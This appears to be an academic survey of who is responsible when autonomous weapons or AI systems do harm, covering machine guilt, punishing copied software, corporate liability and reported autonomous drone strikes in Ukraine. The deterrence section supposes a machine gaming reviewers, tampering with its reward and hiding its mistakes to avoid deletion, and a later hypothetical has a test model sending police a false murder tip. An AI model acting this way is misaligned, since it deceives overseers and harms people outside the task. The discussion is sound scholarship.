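Cogley argues that a useful military robot could not rely on fixed rules, because the people it works among behave in varied and unexpected ways. Even a supermarket self-checkout needs an employee nearby for unusual cases. The robot would therefore have to learn from experience, and people learn much of how to behave from criticism and the threat of rejection. Since the robot would sometimes make mistakes, it would also need something that turns criticism into better conduct. Guilt partly serves this purpose in people, and Cogley calls the equivalent in a robot "machine guilt".

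Machine guilt has three parts. The robot represents that it did something wrong, represents how serious the wrong was, and revises its assessment of the actions open to it because of these representations. None of this has to be unpleasant for the robot. Cogley notes that even in people the sensory side of pain can occur without the unpleasantness, and supposes that engineers could build a robot with only the useful part of guilt. Such a robot would have little or no moral status, so an army could send it into danger without the qualms it ought to have about sending soldiers. If Cogley is right, this removes Sparrow's dilemma.

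To show that the idea is feasible, Cogley adapts a proposal for self-driving cars. Engineers would collect recordings of real battles and simulations, people would score the possible actions as morally better or worse, and a neural network would learn from the scores. Ronald Arkin and colleagues had already built a rudimentary system that used a simple form of guilt to respond to battlefield information.

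Cogley then argues that a robot of this kind would deserve blame, at least within the field people had trained it for. One function of blame is to mark an act as wrong, and the robot's act would be wrong. Another is to get the wrongdoer to acknowledge the wrong, which the robot could do by reporting that it was revising its representations.

Current language models can answer a reprimand with a graceful apology, but apologizing doesn't change their parameters. To behave better next month, a model would need retraining or a memory that it consults before it acts. It is also unclear how much the word "guilt" adds. An email filter that learns its user's preferences also changes after correction, and nobody thinks it deserves blame. Cogley's robot differs from the filter only if it represents its act *as wrong*, and Keshet and Semler disagree about whether a machine can do that.

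### Punishing something that has copies

Cogley concedes that treatment that does no harm may not strictly count as punishment. He uses "punishment*" to mean destroying or disabling a robot in a way that expresses condemnation, and argues that this could serve most of the purposes for which we punish people. If all we lose is the pleasure of hurting an offender, he thinks we should not regret losing it.

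Unlike a soldier, however, software can be copied and restored to an earlier version. Suppose an air force flies a hundred aircraft with the same learned model, and one of them bombs the surrendering column. It might do so, as in one version of the case Cogley describes, because it has information about an earlier incident in which enemy troops pretended to surrender and then opened fire. The air force could delete the model from that aircraft, retrain it, or restore last month's copy.

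An individual deserves blame or punishment for what that individual did. If one of a hundred aircraft running the same software did something wrong, the other ninety-nine would have done the same in its place, but they did nothing. The air force should still retrain all of them, and nobody would consider that a punishment of the ninety-nine. If it erased the wrong aircraft's software by mistake, it would reload a backup and owe no apology. Copies that learned separately would gradually diverge, which would give the air force a reason to single one out, but a mechanic has the same sort of reason to single out a faulty engine.

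*Punishing Robots* accepts that retribution is impossible here and argues that this matters little. The laws of war exist mainly to limit harm, and states often give up retribution for the sake of peace, as the Allies did when they granted immunity to Emperor Hirohito of Japan. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a war criminal must suffer whatever the consequences. It answers Sparrow's original worry less well, because the Allies' decision left everyone free to blame Hirohito. Sparrow wanted someone to be responsible for the deaths, whether or not a court punished that person.

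The same paper explains how a machine could be deterred. Any useful military system works towards goals, so a commander can influence it by threatening to frustrate them. For example, a commander could order a machine to clear a house of armed opponents and warn that if it kills any unarmed person, the mission will be declared a failure with a probability of 90 per cent. A machine that aimed only at success would have at most a 10 per cent chance of it after such a killing, so it would spare the unarmed as long as it put its chance of success without killing them above 10 per cent. If it estimated that chance at 5 per cent, it might shoot.

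A simpler order, to kill no more than three unarmed people, can permit avoidable deaths near the end of a mission. The paper gives the example of a house with four rooms and three civilians in each. A machine that has cleared three rooms without a death can throw grenades into the last one and still meet its orders, so human supervisors would have to keep adjusting the penalty. The machine might also try to get a favourable verdict instead of behaving well, since a reviewer can only count the deaths he knows about. The paper describes a related danger, that the machine might tamper with its own reward, as unlikely to be serious at the level of sophistication it discusses.

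In all these examples, the threat works because a person wrote it into the order. That person has decided how much a civilian's life weighs against the mission, and according to the paper, the people who draft a machine's rules of engagement would be to blame for disproportionate attacks. Ordinary deterrence, where others see an offender's fate and behave better, is harder to reproduce. Deleting one aircraft would influence the rest only if their designers had made them averse to deletion, and a weapon with that aversion would have a reason to hide its mistakes.

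Reform is the purpose of punishment that best fits machines. Retraining can reach every copy at once, and a retrained machine will not relapse through weakness of will. Engineers would still have to check that retraining had not made the aircraft too ready to accept false surrenders. But retraining works equally well if nobody blames the machine. Cogley admits that designers could build robots that correct themselves as soon as someone tells them they did wrong, and that whether to do so depends on how closely we want to imitate human punishment. This is a large concession, because punishment would play no part in reforming such robots.

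Public condemnation has an audience besides the offender, so it may not matter that a machine feels nothing. Cogley mentions that medieval courts executed pigs for murder. But a gesture towards the relatives means little if the air force gives up nothing to make it, and deleting a program that is backed up gives up almost nothing. The air force would lose much more by grounding all hundred aircraft, so the relatives could take that seriously. They would learn something about the air force, though, because it would be making the sacrifice rather than the machine.

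### Companies, ships and legal persons

The law already assigns responsibility to some things that cannot feel pain. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the responsibility the law assigned to individuals fell far short of the harm. List argues that the company itself should have borne responsibility, in addition to its employees.

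List sets three conditions for holding an entity responsible: it can make judgements about right and wrong and act on them, has the information it needs for those judgements, and has control over its choices. He does not think it is enough that nobody else is available to blame, since we might then blame a hurricane. Well-organised companies can meet the conditions. They have compliance departments and ethics committees, and outsiders can argue against a decision and get reasons in reply. List thinks that an AI system could in principle meet the conditions too, but that existing systems do not. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy goes further in a passage that Bhargava and Velasquez quote in *Corporate Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He finds it unreasonable for criminal law to cover companies but not AI systems, which he says simulate human attributes much better.

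The comparison shows that responsibility in law does not require feelings, but it leaves out two things that make it worthwhile to hold companies responsible. One is money. A court can take a company's assets, but an army's aircraft owns nothing, so the state would have to pay any fine. To address this, List proposes that regulators license autonomous systems for high-stakes uses only if the system, or a legal representative, is fit to be held responsible, and suggests backing this with assets, guarantees or insurance. He wants to prevent people from escaping the consequences of a harmful decision by saying "the algorithm did it".

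The other omission is the people who make up a company. List considers the objection that a company responds to reasons only because its members do. He replies that the mechanism doesn't matter as long as the organisation responds, and that an AI system would simply need a different one. This seems a fair answer about reasons, but a company also has members who lose money when it pays a fine, feel ashamed when a newspaper describes what it did, and can resign or rewrite the safety procedures. An AI system has only its makers, owners and users, and List himself notes that people make up a company but usually only cause an AI system to exist.

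*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List's article, objects to the licensing proposal on different grounds, arguing that requiring AI to be "moral" is too onerous given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that agreements to transfer liability can fill a gap only by relying on forms of group responsibility that are already independently justified.

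Legal personhood would allow an AI system to be a party to a court case. In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended exploring the status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would have to make good any damage they caused. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) makes a more limited proposal. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so that an AI system could face sanctions without having a vote and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious. In this report's terms, the proposal would make the system liable without making it morally responsible.

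Leibo and colleagues base their proposal on maritime law. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner hides abroad behind a chain of companies, so courts let claimants sue the ship itself. If nobody appears to defend the ship and pay the claim, the court can seize and sell it. They have in mind an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. A registrar could require such an agent to hold capital or insurance before it does business, and a court could then take the money or cancel the registration. The proposal depends on tracking agents' identities, because a sanctioned agent could copy itself and return under a new name.

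This might work well for an ownerless trading program. It would do less for the relatives of the bombed soldiers, because a military aircraft normally has a known owner with the money to compensate them. Arresting a ship also puts pressure on its owner, who stands to lose something valuable, but an army that lost one registered copy of a program would lose very little.

### Blame without desert

In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) ask what blaming a machine would achieve, rather than whether it deserves blame. They consider systems that are agents in the minimal sense of representing how things are, having goals, and acting on both. Like Sparrow, they doubt that such systems can suffer retribution, but they do not think retribution is valuable.

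Blame can also change a system's behaviour if the system can learn from it. Other functions of blame do not require its target to learn. We still discuss the crimes of American slaveholders and German Nazis, who can no longer explain themselves or apologise, because doing so helps us think about what we should do. We also protest against those crimes. Altehenger and Menges argue that pedestrians could protest in the same way against a self-driving car that puts saving its passengers time above other people's safety. By blaming the car, they would show one another which standards they hold and whose side they are on.

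Blame can also change a relationship. Altehenger and Menges take an example from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, in which the butler Stevens draws up the staff plan. If he became careless, his employer would give the job to someone else. If an AI system had replaced Stevens and began neglecting the plan to hunt for bargains online, the employer would stop relying on it for much the same reason.

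They conclude that we have some reason to blame AI systems, though other reasons may outweigh it. They add that the usual objection to blaming the undeserving is that it hurts them unfairly, and that this objection does not apply to a machine if blame cannot hurt it.

The comparison with dead wrongdoers is doubtful. Protest against slaveholders makes sense even though they cannot hear it, because they, unlike an earthquake, were responsible for what they did. Altehenger and Menges could say that the car, unlike an earthquake, has priorities to which pedestrians can object. But somebody chose those priorities, or chose the training that produced them, and in most cases the pedestrians would do better to complain to the manufacturer. The butler example is more convincing, but it shows only that we can withdraw our trust from a machine, as we do with unreliable cars.

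### The retribution gap

People may want to punish someone even when philosophers can find nobody who deserves it, which John Danaher calls a retribution gap. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, he argues that when an agent causes serious harm, people look for someone to blame and punish. As robots become more common, they will cause more of the harm, and people will try to blame the robots or their makers. But robots lack the capacities that would make them deserve punishment, and their makers will often have done nothing bad enough to deserve it.

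Danaher distinguishes this from a gap in compensation. If nobody was at fault, the law can still make a manufacturer pay, or an insurance fund can pay the victims. But retribution requires real guilt, which for Danaher means intention, recklessness or gross negligence. He was writing about ordinary civilian robots and does not object to their use, but he fears that frustrated people will find scapegoats or lose confidence in the law.

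His claim that people are natural retributivists rests partly on experiments in which participants matched punishments to the wrongdoer's guilt or paid to punish those who broke a group's norms. In a draft of *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2023) say the psychological evidence is more mixed than he suggests. Some philosophers also deny that the desire for retribution should count for much. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* argues that retributive intuitions cannot justify punishing anyone for harm caused by a robot when there is no clear candidate for blame.

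Danaher expected people to try to blame robots, whereas Sparrow wrote that we typically baulk at the idea that a robot could be morally responsible. Kneer and Christen tested these views with the surrender case in the published version of *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024). They recruited 398 people online and excluded those who failed an attention test, answered the first main question within 15 seconds of starting to read, or were not native speakers of the survey's language. This left 307 participants: 103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany.

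Each participant read one of two versions of a story, chosen at random. In both, a General Smith sends a combat aircraft to attack an enemy factory, and the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing everyone. The pilot is either Woods, "an experienced human pilot", or EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how causally and morally responsible the pilot and the general were for the deaths.

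Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong whoever flew the aircraft. The small difference between the versions was not statistically significant (p = 0.207; chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five). Answers varied only slightly between the countries. Kneer and Christen found that people were quite willing to hold the autonomous system morally responsible and partly excused the humans who worked with such systems.

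The experiment has some limits. Describing the machine as "fully capable of taking its own decisions" assumes much of what philosophers dispute, and may have invited blame. Participants also always rated the pilot before the general, and a different order might have changed the ratings. Among other studies, Kneer and Christen mention work by Shank and DeSanti, who used real cases and found that people judged AI systems less harshly than humans, but also several studies that found equal or greater blame for machines.

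Cogley describes a 2012 experiment in which people met an actual robot, Robovie. Participants had to find seven objects in a room to win a game, and Robovie insisted that they had found only five, although they had found more. Researchers were secretly controlling the robot, but 71 per cent of participants believed that it was acting entirely on its own. Afterwards, 65 per cent held it accountable to some degree, while nobody held a vending machine accountable. These findings fit Danaher's prediction that people will try to blame robots, but they do not show that people are right to do so. If robots do not deserve punishment, the retribution gap remains even when people are content to blame a machine.

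### Would the makers and commanders escape?

The most troubling result for anyone who wants to blame machines is that humans are partly excused. Blaming the aircraft doesn't change what the general did, but if people divide blame as though there were a fixed amount of it, they will blame the general less.

Kneer and Christen distinguish honest mistakes of this kind from manipulation. Drawing on Danaher, they warn that manufacturers, owners or users could exploit our habits of blame to shift blame onto the robot. This would be easy, since soldiers have given names such as "Boomer" to robots with no autonomy, and a company could give a weapon a human voice and have it apologise.

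Altehenger and Menges take the objection seriously and offer three replies. First, the reason to blame a machine is only one of several reasons to consider, and the danger of shielding a guilty person may outweigh it. Second, sometimes no person is guilty, so there is nobody to shield. Third, when the guilty person is out of reach, we sometimes have to respond immediately, perhaps to show a victim our support.

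The last reply suits a passer-by who shouts at a self-driving car, but not an air force, which can always send an officer to explain how the aircraft came to be there and who approved its use. The officer may be blameless, but she can answer questions, and the relatives are entitled to her answers before anyone tells them the machine was at fault. The reply about cases without a guilty person is sound if such cases exist. Sparrow believes they do, because he thinks the programmers and commanders of a sufficiently autonomous weapon would lack the control that blame requires.

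## If the machine is not responsible, is anyone?

In 2004, before Sparrow, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that a machine that keeps learning while it operates can do harm that leaves nobody to blame. He called this a "responsibility gap". We normally blame the manufacturer if a machine fails to meet its specification, and the user if she misuses a machine that meets it. But a learning machine can do harm even when it works as designed and its user follows the instructions. Matthias concluded that we could then fairly blame neither the manufacturer nor the user, because neither could have predicted what the machine would do.

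Sparrow applied this idea to war. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A just war requires that we can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths we cause.
2. We cannot fairly hold a weapon's programmers responsible for an act that they could neither predict nor control.
3. We cannot fairly hold the commander responsible, because her orders did not determine what the weapon chose to do.
4. We cannot hold the weapon responsible, because it cannot suffer punishment.
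5. There are no other candidates.
6. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow gives two reasons for the second premise. First, if the manufacturer has warned the air force that the aircraft may attack the wrong targets, whoever sends it out anyway becomes responsible. Second, a machine that learns will make choices that reflect its experience as much as its programming, so blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

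The third premise is more controversial, since armed forces prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons but not for a weapon that really picks its own targets. If autonomy were only unpredictability, more autonomous weapons would be less accurate, but their makers promise greater accuracy. He infers that autonomy must be an ability to choose otherwise, which the commander does not control. He admits that the nature of this ability remains "somewhat mysterious", even though much of his argument depends on it.

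The argument applies only to weapons intelligent enough to choose their own ends but unable to feel pleasure or pain. Champagne and Tonkens (2013) say in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* that no military robot then in existence fitted this description. The argument also doesn't cover cases where blame is clear, such as when an officer sends a weapon to kill civilians. According to Oimann (2023), whose *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* surveys the debate about lethal autonomous weapon systems, those who believe in the gap claim only that no individual user deserves moral blame for a particular harm after the event.

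### Child soldiers

To show that such a gap is possible, Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, whom their commanders do not fully control and who are not responsible as adults would be. He adds that this lack of control has nothing to do with reliability. A child assassin might be more likely to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height, but the child could always decide to do something else. There seems to be a range of agents who are too independent for us to attribute their acts to whoever sent them, but not developed enough to be responsible themselves. Sparrow can easily imagine machines becoming independent enough to fall within this range, but he finds it difficult to imagine them developing enough to be responsible.

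Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, agree that the range exists. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in England abducted and killed a toddler. If their parents could not have foreseen it, nobody was fully morally responsible for his death. But Simpson and Müller deny that child soldiers leave such a gap. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted children, armed them and led them into attacks that were likely to result in unjust killings. He and his adult lieutenants are responsible for those killings. The same holds in milder cases. Someone who gives a learner the keys to a car and lets him drive off alone is negligent, even though the learner is partly competent.

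This seems right about Kony. His case shows that people who arm a fighter are not excused just because the fighter makes his own decision to shoot. But in both examples, someone is already at fault before the first shot, because nobody may send children into battle, however well trained they are. An officer who sends out an aircraft that has passed every reasonable test has not obviously done anything comparable. Simpson and Müller do not think that using an autonomous weapon is always negligent, so they need a different account of responsibility for deaths that occur when nobody has been negligent.

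### Does every wrongful death need a culprit?

They say that some of these deaths are nobody's fault, and that this need not make the weapon impermissible. They compare the weapon to a bridge. The bridge's engineer has to meet a "tolerance level", which is how reliable the bridge ought to be, given its cost, its value and the people a collapse would endanger. The bridge might have to last 100 years, carry vehicles of up to 5 tons and survive a magnitude 5 earthquake. If a 7-ton truck brings it down, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because there is too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if it collapses in a flood that comes once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is responsible, because building a bridge strong enough to survive it would have wasted money that people needed elsewhere.

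Public authorities would decide how reliably a weapon must tell combatants from civilians. Engineers would have to build it to that standard, and commanders would have to use it only in the conditions it was licensed for. Anyone who failed in these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone did their duty and the weapon still killed a civilian, nobody would be to blame, although the state might owe compensation. Simpson and Müller say it could be permissible to use a weapon that attacked one civilian for every hundred combatants.

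The civilians, of course, never agreed to this, and the soldiers whom the weapon replaces no longer face any danger. To decide whether such a distribution of risk is fair, Simpson and Müller extend an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, and a government can choose among several policies:

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
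|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F leads to fewer deaths than E, but it makes a million people five times less safe than they were in order to protect the rest. Policy G is also unequal, but everyone is safer than before. An autonomous weapon resembles G, with soldiers as the group that faces no risk, if it endangers enemy civilians less than an all-human army would. Simpson and Müller make this a condition of using the weapon, and they also require that the remaining danger be as low as technology allows.

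Someone who shares Sparrow's worry can reply that the aircraft, unlike a flood, had reasons for bombing the prisoners. Simpson and Müller largely concede the difference, since the malfunctions they consider blameless involve less autonomous machines, whose goals programmers have fixed. Their account therefore fits a weapon that mistakes a tractor for a tank much better than it fits one that takes revenge.

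A second reply is that civilian deaths within an accepted rate are not accidents, because somebody knew roughly how many people would die. But I think this helps Simpson and Müller, because whoever accepted the rate can be asked to defend it. Sparrow thinks we owe the victims' relatives an answer, and they could at least learn who had judged the risk acceptable, and why. The official who made that judgement would be answerable to them even if she had done nothing wrong.

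### What commanders and makers control

In a 2019 article on responsibility for killer robots, Johannes Himmelreich disputes the premise about the commander. He argues that she can have enough control over whether a weapon does harm even though it selects the target, and that being in command can make a superior responsible. His argument has considerable merit, because the commander decides whether, where and when the aircraft flies, and against which enemy. Oimann describes Sven Nyholm's related view, which compares a military robot to a child gardening under a parent's supervision. The child may do most of the digging, but the parent started the work and can stop it.

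Blame requires knowledge as well as control, and Oimann's main doubt is about knowledge. An officer trains her soldiers and gets to know them, but other people train the weapon, often long before she sees it. It would be hard to establish what she ought to have known about its behaviour. If we blame her anyway, it may be only because of her position in the chain of command.

Miller (2025) argues in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* that a commander knows, or should know, that such a weapon is unpredictable, even if she does not know what it will do. Politicians and commanders who deploy it anyway are morally responsible if it causes unjust harm, and any designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. Miller sees nothing unusual in shared responsibility. A soldier might report a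 man who seems to be burying a bomb, after which analysts study video from a drone, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. In Miller's view, they all kill the man together and are jointly responsible for his death.

The reasoning resembles what we would say of the officer who skipped her training, whose ignorance is her own doing, but it needs a qualification. Everyone who drives knows that driving is dangerous, but we blame a reckless driver who kills a pedestrian and not a careful one. Miller is right that the people who deployed the weapon are to blame for what followed if the risk was unreasonable, but if it was reasonable, his principle would blame them for bad luck. He thinks that how reasonable it is to use such a weapon depends on its payload and range, the distance to the nearest civilians, and what is at stake in the war.

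Together, Miller, Simpson and Müller leave little of Sparrow's responsibility gap. Either someone took an unreasonable risk and is to blame, or the risk was reasonable and someone can explain why. But they cannot assign blame in proportion to the act. If an autonomous aircraft deliberately massacres prisoners, people will want to hold someone responsible for murder, but an inquiry may find nothing worse than an officer who took an unreasonable risk.

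In *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, Robillard (2025) argues that no responsibility gap is possible. He reasons that if an autonomous weapon really makes decisions, it is responsible for them, and it also has rights, or at least interests that we ought to consider. If it does not, responsibility falls on the people who designed and used it. Robillard thinks no machine really makes decisions, and that what looks like a weapon's decision is its programmers' shared intention in physical form.

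Both halves of this dilemma are open to question. The two boys in the English case made a decision but were not fully responsible for it, so being a decision-maker is not enough for full responsibility. Robillard also accepts that there are genuine accidents for which no one is responsible, so people are not always responsible when a tool does harm. His stronger point is a practical worry that if engineers and officers hear that a weapon is "fully autonomous" and that its acts fall into a responsibility gap, they may conclude that its mistakes have nothing to do with them.

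### Taking responsibility in advance

If it is hard to find someone responsible after the fact, an army could appoint someone in advance. Champagne and Tonkens propose a "blank check", under which a president, a general or someone of similar standing would accept, as a condition of holding office, the blame for whatever autonomous weapons do in war, even if she had no other connection with their acts. The proposal openly borrows from scapegoating, but unlike a scapegoat, this official knows what the weapons are like and consents. Champagne and Tonkens compare her to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for what her officers do. She would also receive the praise if the weapons behaved well. Since she would face punishment for their crimes, she would have every reason to insist on thorough testing. If nobody was willing to accept the blame, the army should not use the weapons.

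In 2022, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard made a similar suggestion, which they call a "moral gambit". Designers, developers and users of an autonomous weapon would knowingly accept responsibility for effects they could not predict, and hope that nothing went wrong. Taddeo and Blanchard allow this only for weapons with a non-lethal purpose, because using lethal ones would mean gambling with other people's lives. Their version therefore cannot make anyone responsible for the bombing Sparrow describes.

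I doubt that accepting blame makes a person blameworthy. A father who offers to go to prison for his son's robbery does not become guilty of it. Promises can create duties, so a general who has signed a blank check would owe the relatives an explanation and perhaps her resignation, and she would have little ground for complaint if the state held her to the agreement. But resentment is a response to what someone did, and the relatives would be right to resent her for the massacre only if sending the aircraft was wrong given what she knew. In that case, Miller could blame her even if she had signed nothing. Oimann makes the related criticism that such arrangements settle who must put things right but do not satisfy the victims' resentment.

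Champagne and Tonkens foresee this kind of objection. They say it assumes that a responsible person must have caused the act or have some similar link to it, and suggest that in automated warfare we might do better to drop that assumption. Dropping it would give us somebody to punish, but no reason to think that she deserved it.

In *A Moral Bind?*, Chomanski (2023) raises a different worry, about armies themselves. He argues that Taddeo and Blanchard's proposal would probably fail in practice, and he suspects the same of the blank check. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten innocent people, including an aid worker and seven children. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake, and nobody was punished. Chomanski quotes an Amnesty International report on Afghanistan which found that American commanders decide whether a case goes to trial, even if their own conduct is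 in question, and that soldiers have little incentive to report one another. In such a system, an officer could accept responsibility for an unpredictable weapon without expecting to be punished.

Chomanski also considers what would happen if the system worked. Officers might become too cautious, since people would blame them if a weapon killed the wrong person but not if they failed to use one that could have saved lives. His example is from the US Food and Drug Administration, where in the early 1980s a team was ready to approve a new form of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. The team leader's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Chomanski also cites scholars who found that United Nations peacekeepers hardly ever used force to protect civilians,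 even after the massacre at Srebrenica led to broader mandates, partly because they feared penalties for acting more than for failing to act.

The first problem is more serious. Chomanski documents it with the record of the armed forces most likely to use these weapons, while the evidence for the second comes mainly from institutions whose incentives differ from those of an army trying to win a war. Excessive caution would also do the most harm when the weapon was safer than soldiers, and in that case an officer could cite test results to defend her choice to use it.

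*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022), an article from the US Naval Academy's ethics centre, proposes dividing responsibility among several parties instead of placing it all on the person who signs off. It separates the ways we hold people to account and lets institutions assign them to different parties. The company that designed a faulty weapon might have to compensate the victims, while the commander might lose her chance of promotion and others might face prosecution or public disapproval. To find a fair division, the article suggests asking which rules we would choose if we did not know whether we would be the executive, the general or a young lieutenant. A lieutenant who expected to share the blame would insist that the weapon's suppliers share it too.

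This does not make anyone guilty who was not guilty already, but whether someone deserves a penalty matters less when the penalty is a missed promotion than when it is a prison sentence. The article also discusses people whom the rest of the debate overlooks. Consultants test tactics in computer simulations, which indirectly influence what weapons the armed forces buy. The simulations the author had seen included no civilians.

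### Gaps without machines

Long before learning machines existed, people were producing outcomes that nobody had chosen. Suppose three officers vote on a strike. Their procedure requires a majority to agree that the target is military, and a majority to agree that the expected harm to civilians is proportionate.

| | Is the target military? | Is the strike proportionate? | Should we strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
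| Officer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officer B | Yes | No | No |
| Officer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Both conditions pass, so the strike goes ahead, although two of the three officers oppose it. At least Officer A wanted it and can explain why. But suppose the officers also vote on a third condition, that the strike is necessary, and each officer rejects a different condition and accepts the other two. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the army carries out a strike that all three officers considered wrong.

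The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees have studied such procedures mathematically. Roughly, they proved that unless one person dictates the outcome, a procedure of the kind they model will have one of two defects. It may leave a "void", an outcome for which no individual is responsible. Or it may fragment responsibility, so that different people are responsible for different features of the outcome and nobody is responsible for the whole.

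Whether the three officers have left a responsibility void depends on what we can demand of them. The strike depended on each yes vote. If Officer B had denied that the target was military, that question would have failed and the strike would not have gone ahead. But B believed that the target was military, so to prevent a strike he thought disproportionate, he would have had to vote against his own judgement on a different question. If that is too much to ask, he could still have protested once he saw the result. Whoever designed the procedure can also be asked why the officers never voted on the strike itself.

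Oimann distinguishes cases like this, which philosophers call the problem of many hands, from the gap that Sparrow describes. With many hands, we can still hold the group responsible. That is some help if the group is an army with a legal adviser and a budget for reparations, but the relatives still do not know which officer to blame.

An AI system could answer one of the questions in place of an officer, and Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) ask in *The Accountability Horizon* what happens to responsibility in such mixed groups. They set four conditions for a satisfactory way of assigning it to individuals:

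- nobody is responsible for an outcome without having contributed to it causally;
- nobody's responsibility exceeds what they could have predicted;
- for every type of outcome, someone has more than a trivial share of responsibility;
- the shares always add up to the whole.

They prove that no assignment can meet all four in a group where people and AI systems influence one another in a loop and the AI systems are sufficiently autonomous. A system's autonomy is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1: how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. A system that scores 0.8 and 0.5 therefore has an autonomy of 0.4. A satisfactory assignment exists below a threshold that depends on the group's structure, but not above it. Above the threshold, more oversight or auditing makes no difference unless it also makes the systems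 less autonomous.

The conditions can conflict because, if nobody could have predicted more than a small part of what happened, everyone's share of responsibility must be small, and small shares may not add up to the whole. The theorem is therefore only as persuasive as the requirement that they add up. When the 300-year flood destroys the bridge, some blame falls on nobody, and we do not usually think that the system of accountability has broken down. Oimann also points out that responsibility is not a fixed amount that people divide among themselves. For example, three people who together push a car off a cliff can each be fully to blame.

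Tibebu and Shemtaga also tested their theorem's predictions on 3,000 simulated groups, and the predictions held in every one. This checks the mathematics but not whether a real headquarters resembles the model. They say the result holds only within their model and concerns only schemes that assign responsibility to individuals. As an alternative, they mention courts that hold several defendants jointly liable for a harm that cannot be divided between them. The theorem therefore gives armies a reason not to rely on finding a single culprit, but it does not show that nobody will be responsible.

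### Four gaps and a false murder tip

Much of this disagreement comes from using one name for several problems. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished four gaps in 2021:

- a culpability gap, when a harm seems to call for blame or punishment and nobody deserves it;
- a moral accountability gap, when the people involved cannot understand or explain their own part in what happened;
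- a public accountability gap, when citizens cannot get an explanation from officials;
- an active responsibility gap, when the people who build or use a system are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the motivation or ability to carry it out.

Sparrow's argument is about culpability, the hardest of the four to remedy. A system that explains its outputs could help an officer account for her decision but, as Oimann says of technical solutions in general, tracing the causes of a death does not settle who deserves blame. A general who accepts responsibility in advance for what the system does gives the public someone to question. The threat of sanctions may make designers more careful. None of these measures makes an innocent person culpable, but they can all still be worth having.

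A hypothetical civilian case shows how much the four can differ. Suppose an AI company is testing a model with live internet access, and the model sends the police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Nobody at the company intended this, and two months pass before anyone there notices the tip and tells the police.

A person who knowingly invented evidence about a murder would deserve blame and might face prosecution. If the model is not a responsible agent, it deserves neither, and nobody else deserves blame for the tip itself unless someone set up the test carelessly. The company would still have to answer for the tip. If its engineers could reconstruct what the model did and explain their own part in it, there would be no moral accountability gap. Publishing their findings would partly close the public accountability gap, though late. The delay is a matter of active responsibility, because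 people gave a model access to real websites and took two months to notice what it had done there. The police would have good reason to complain about that delay even if they accepted that nobody was to blame for the tip.

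## Who is answerable in law when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully?

Most of the weapons discussed in the debate about responsibility gaps are hypothetical, but lawyers can now also examine two reported cases from Ukraine in which people died after a weapon chose its own target.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian officials and experts think nobody was steering it. It was flying in a group of about six drones, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Drones of this type had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. Investigators found terrain images for navigation on the computer, and code showing which kinds of target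 the drone could recognise. Operators apparently programmed it to fly to this petrol station and left it to pick a final target there, such as a propane tank. According to The Insider, it failed to get round a nearby building and blew up. The evidence comes from one side in the war, and the newspaper showed no wreckage from the drone that killed the three.

The only source for the other case is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who said in June 2026 that Ukrainian forces had tested a swarm of ten drones near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the drones cut their communications link, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers with no human involved in the final decision. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and its official policy prohibits using AI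 in the last stage of an attack.

### The operator

A prosecutor would probably start with whoever launched the weapon. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, a person is guilty of a crime only if he acted with intent and knowledge, unless the statute provides otherwise. He intends his conduct if he means to engage in it, and a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". He has knowledge if he is aware that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in that way.

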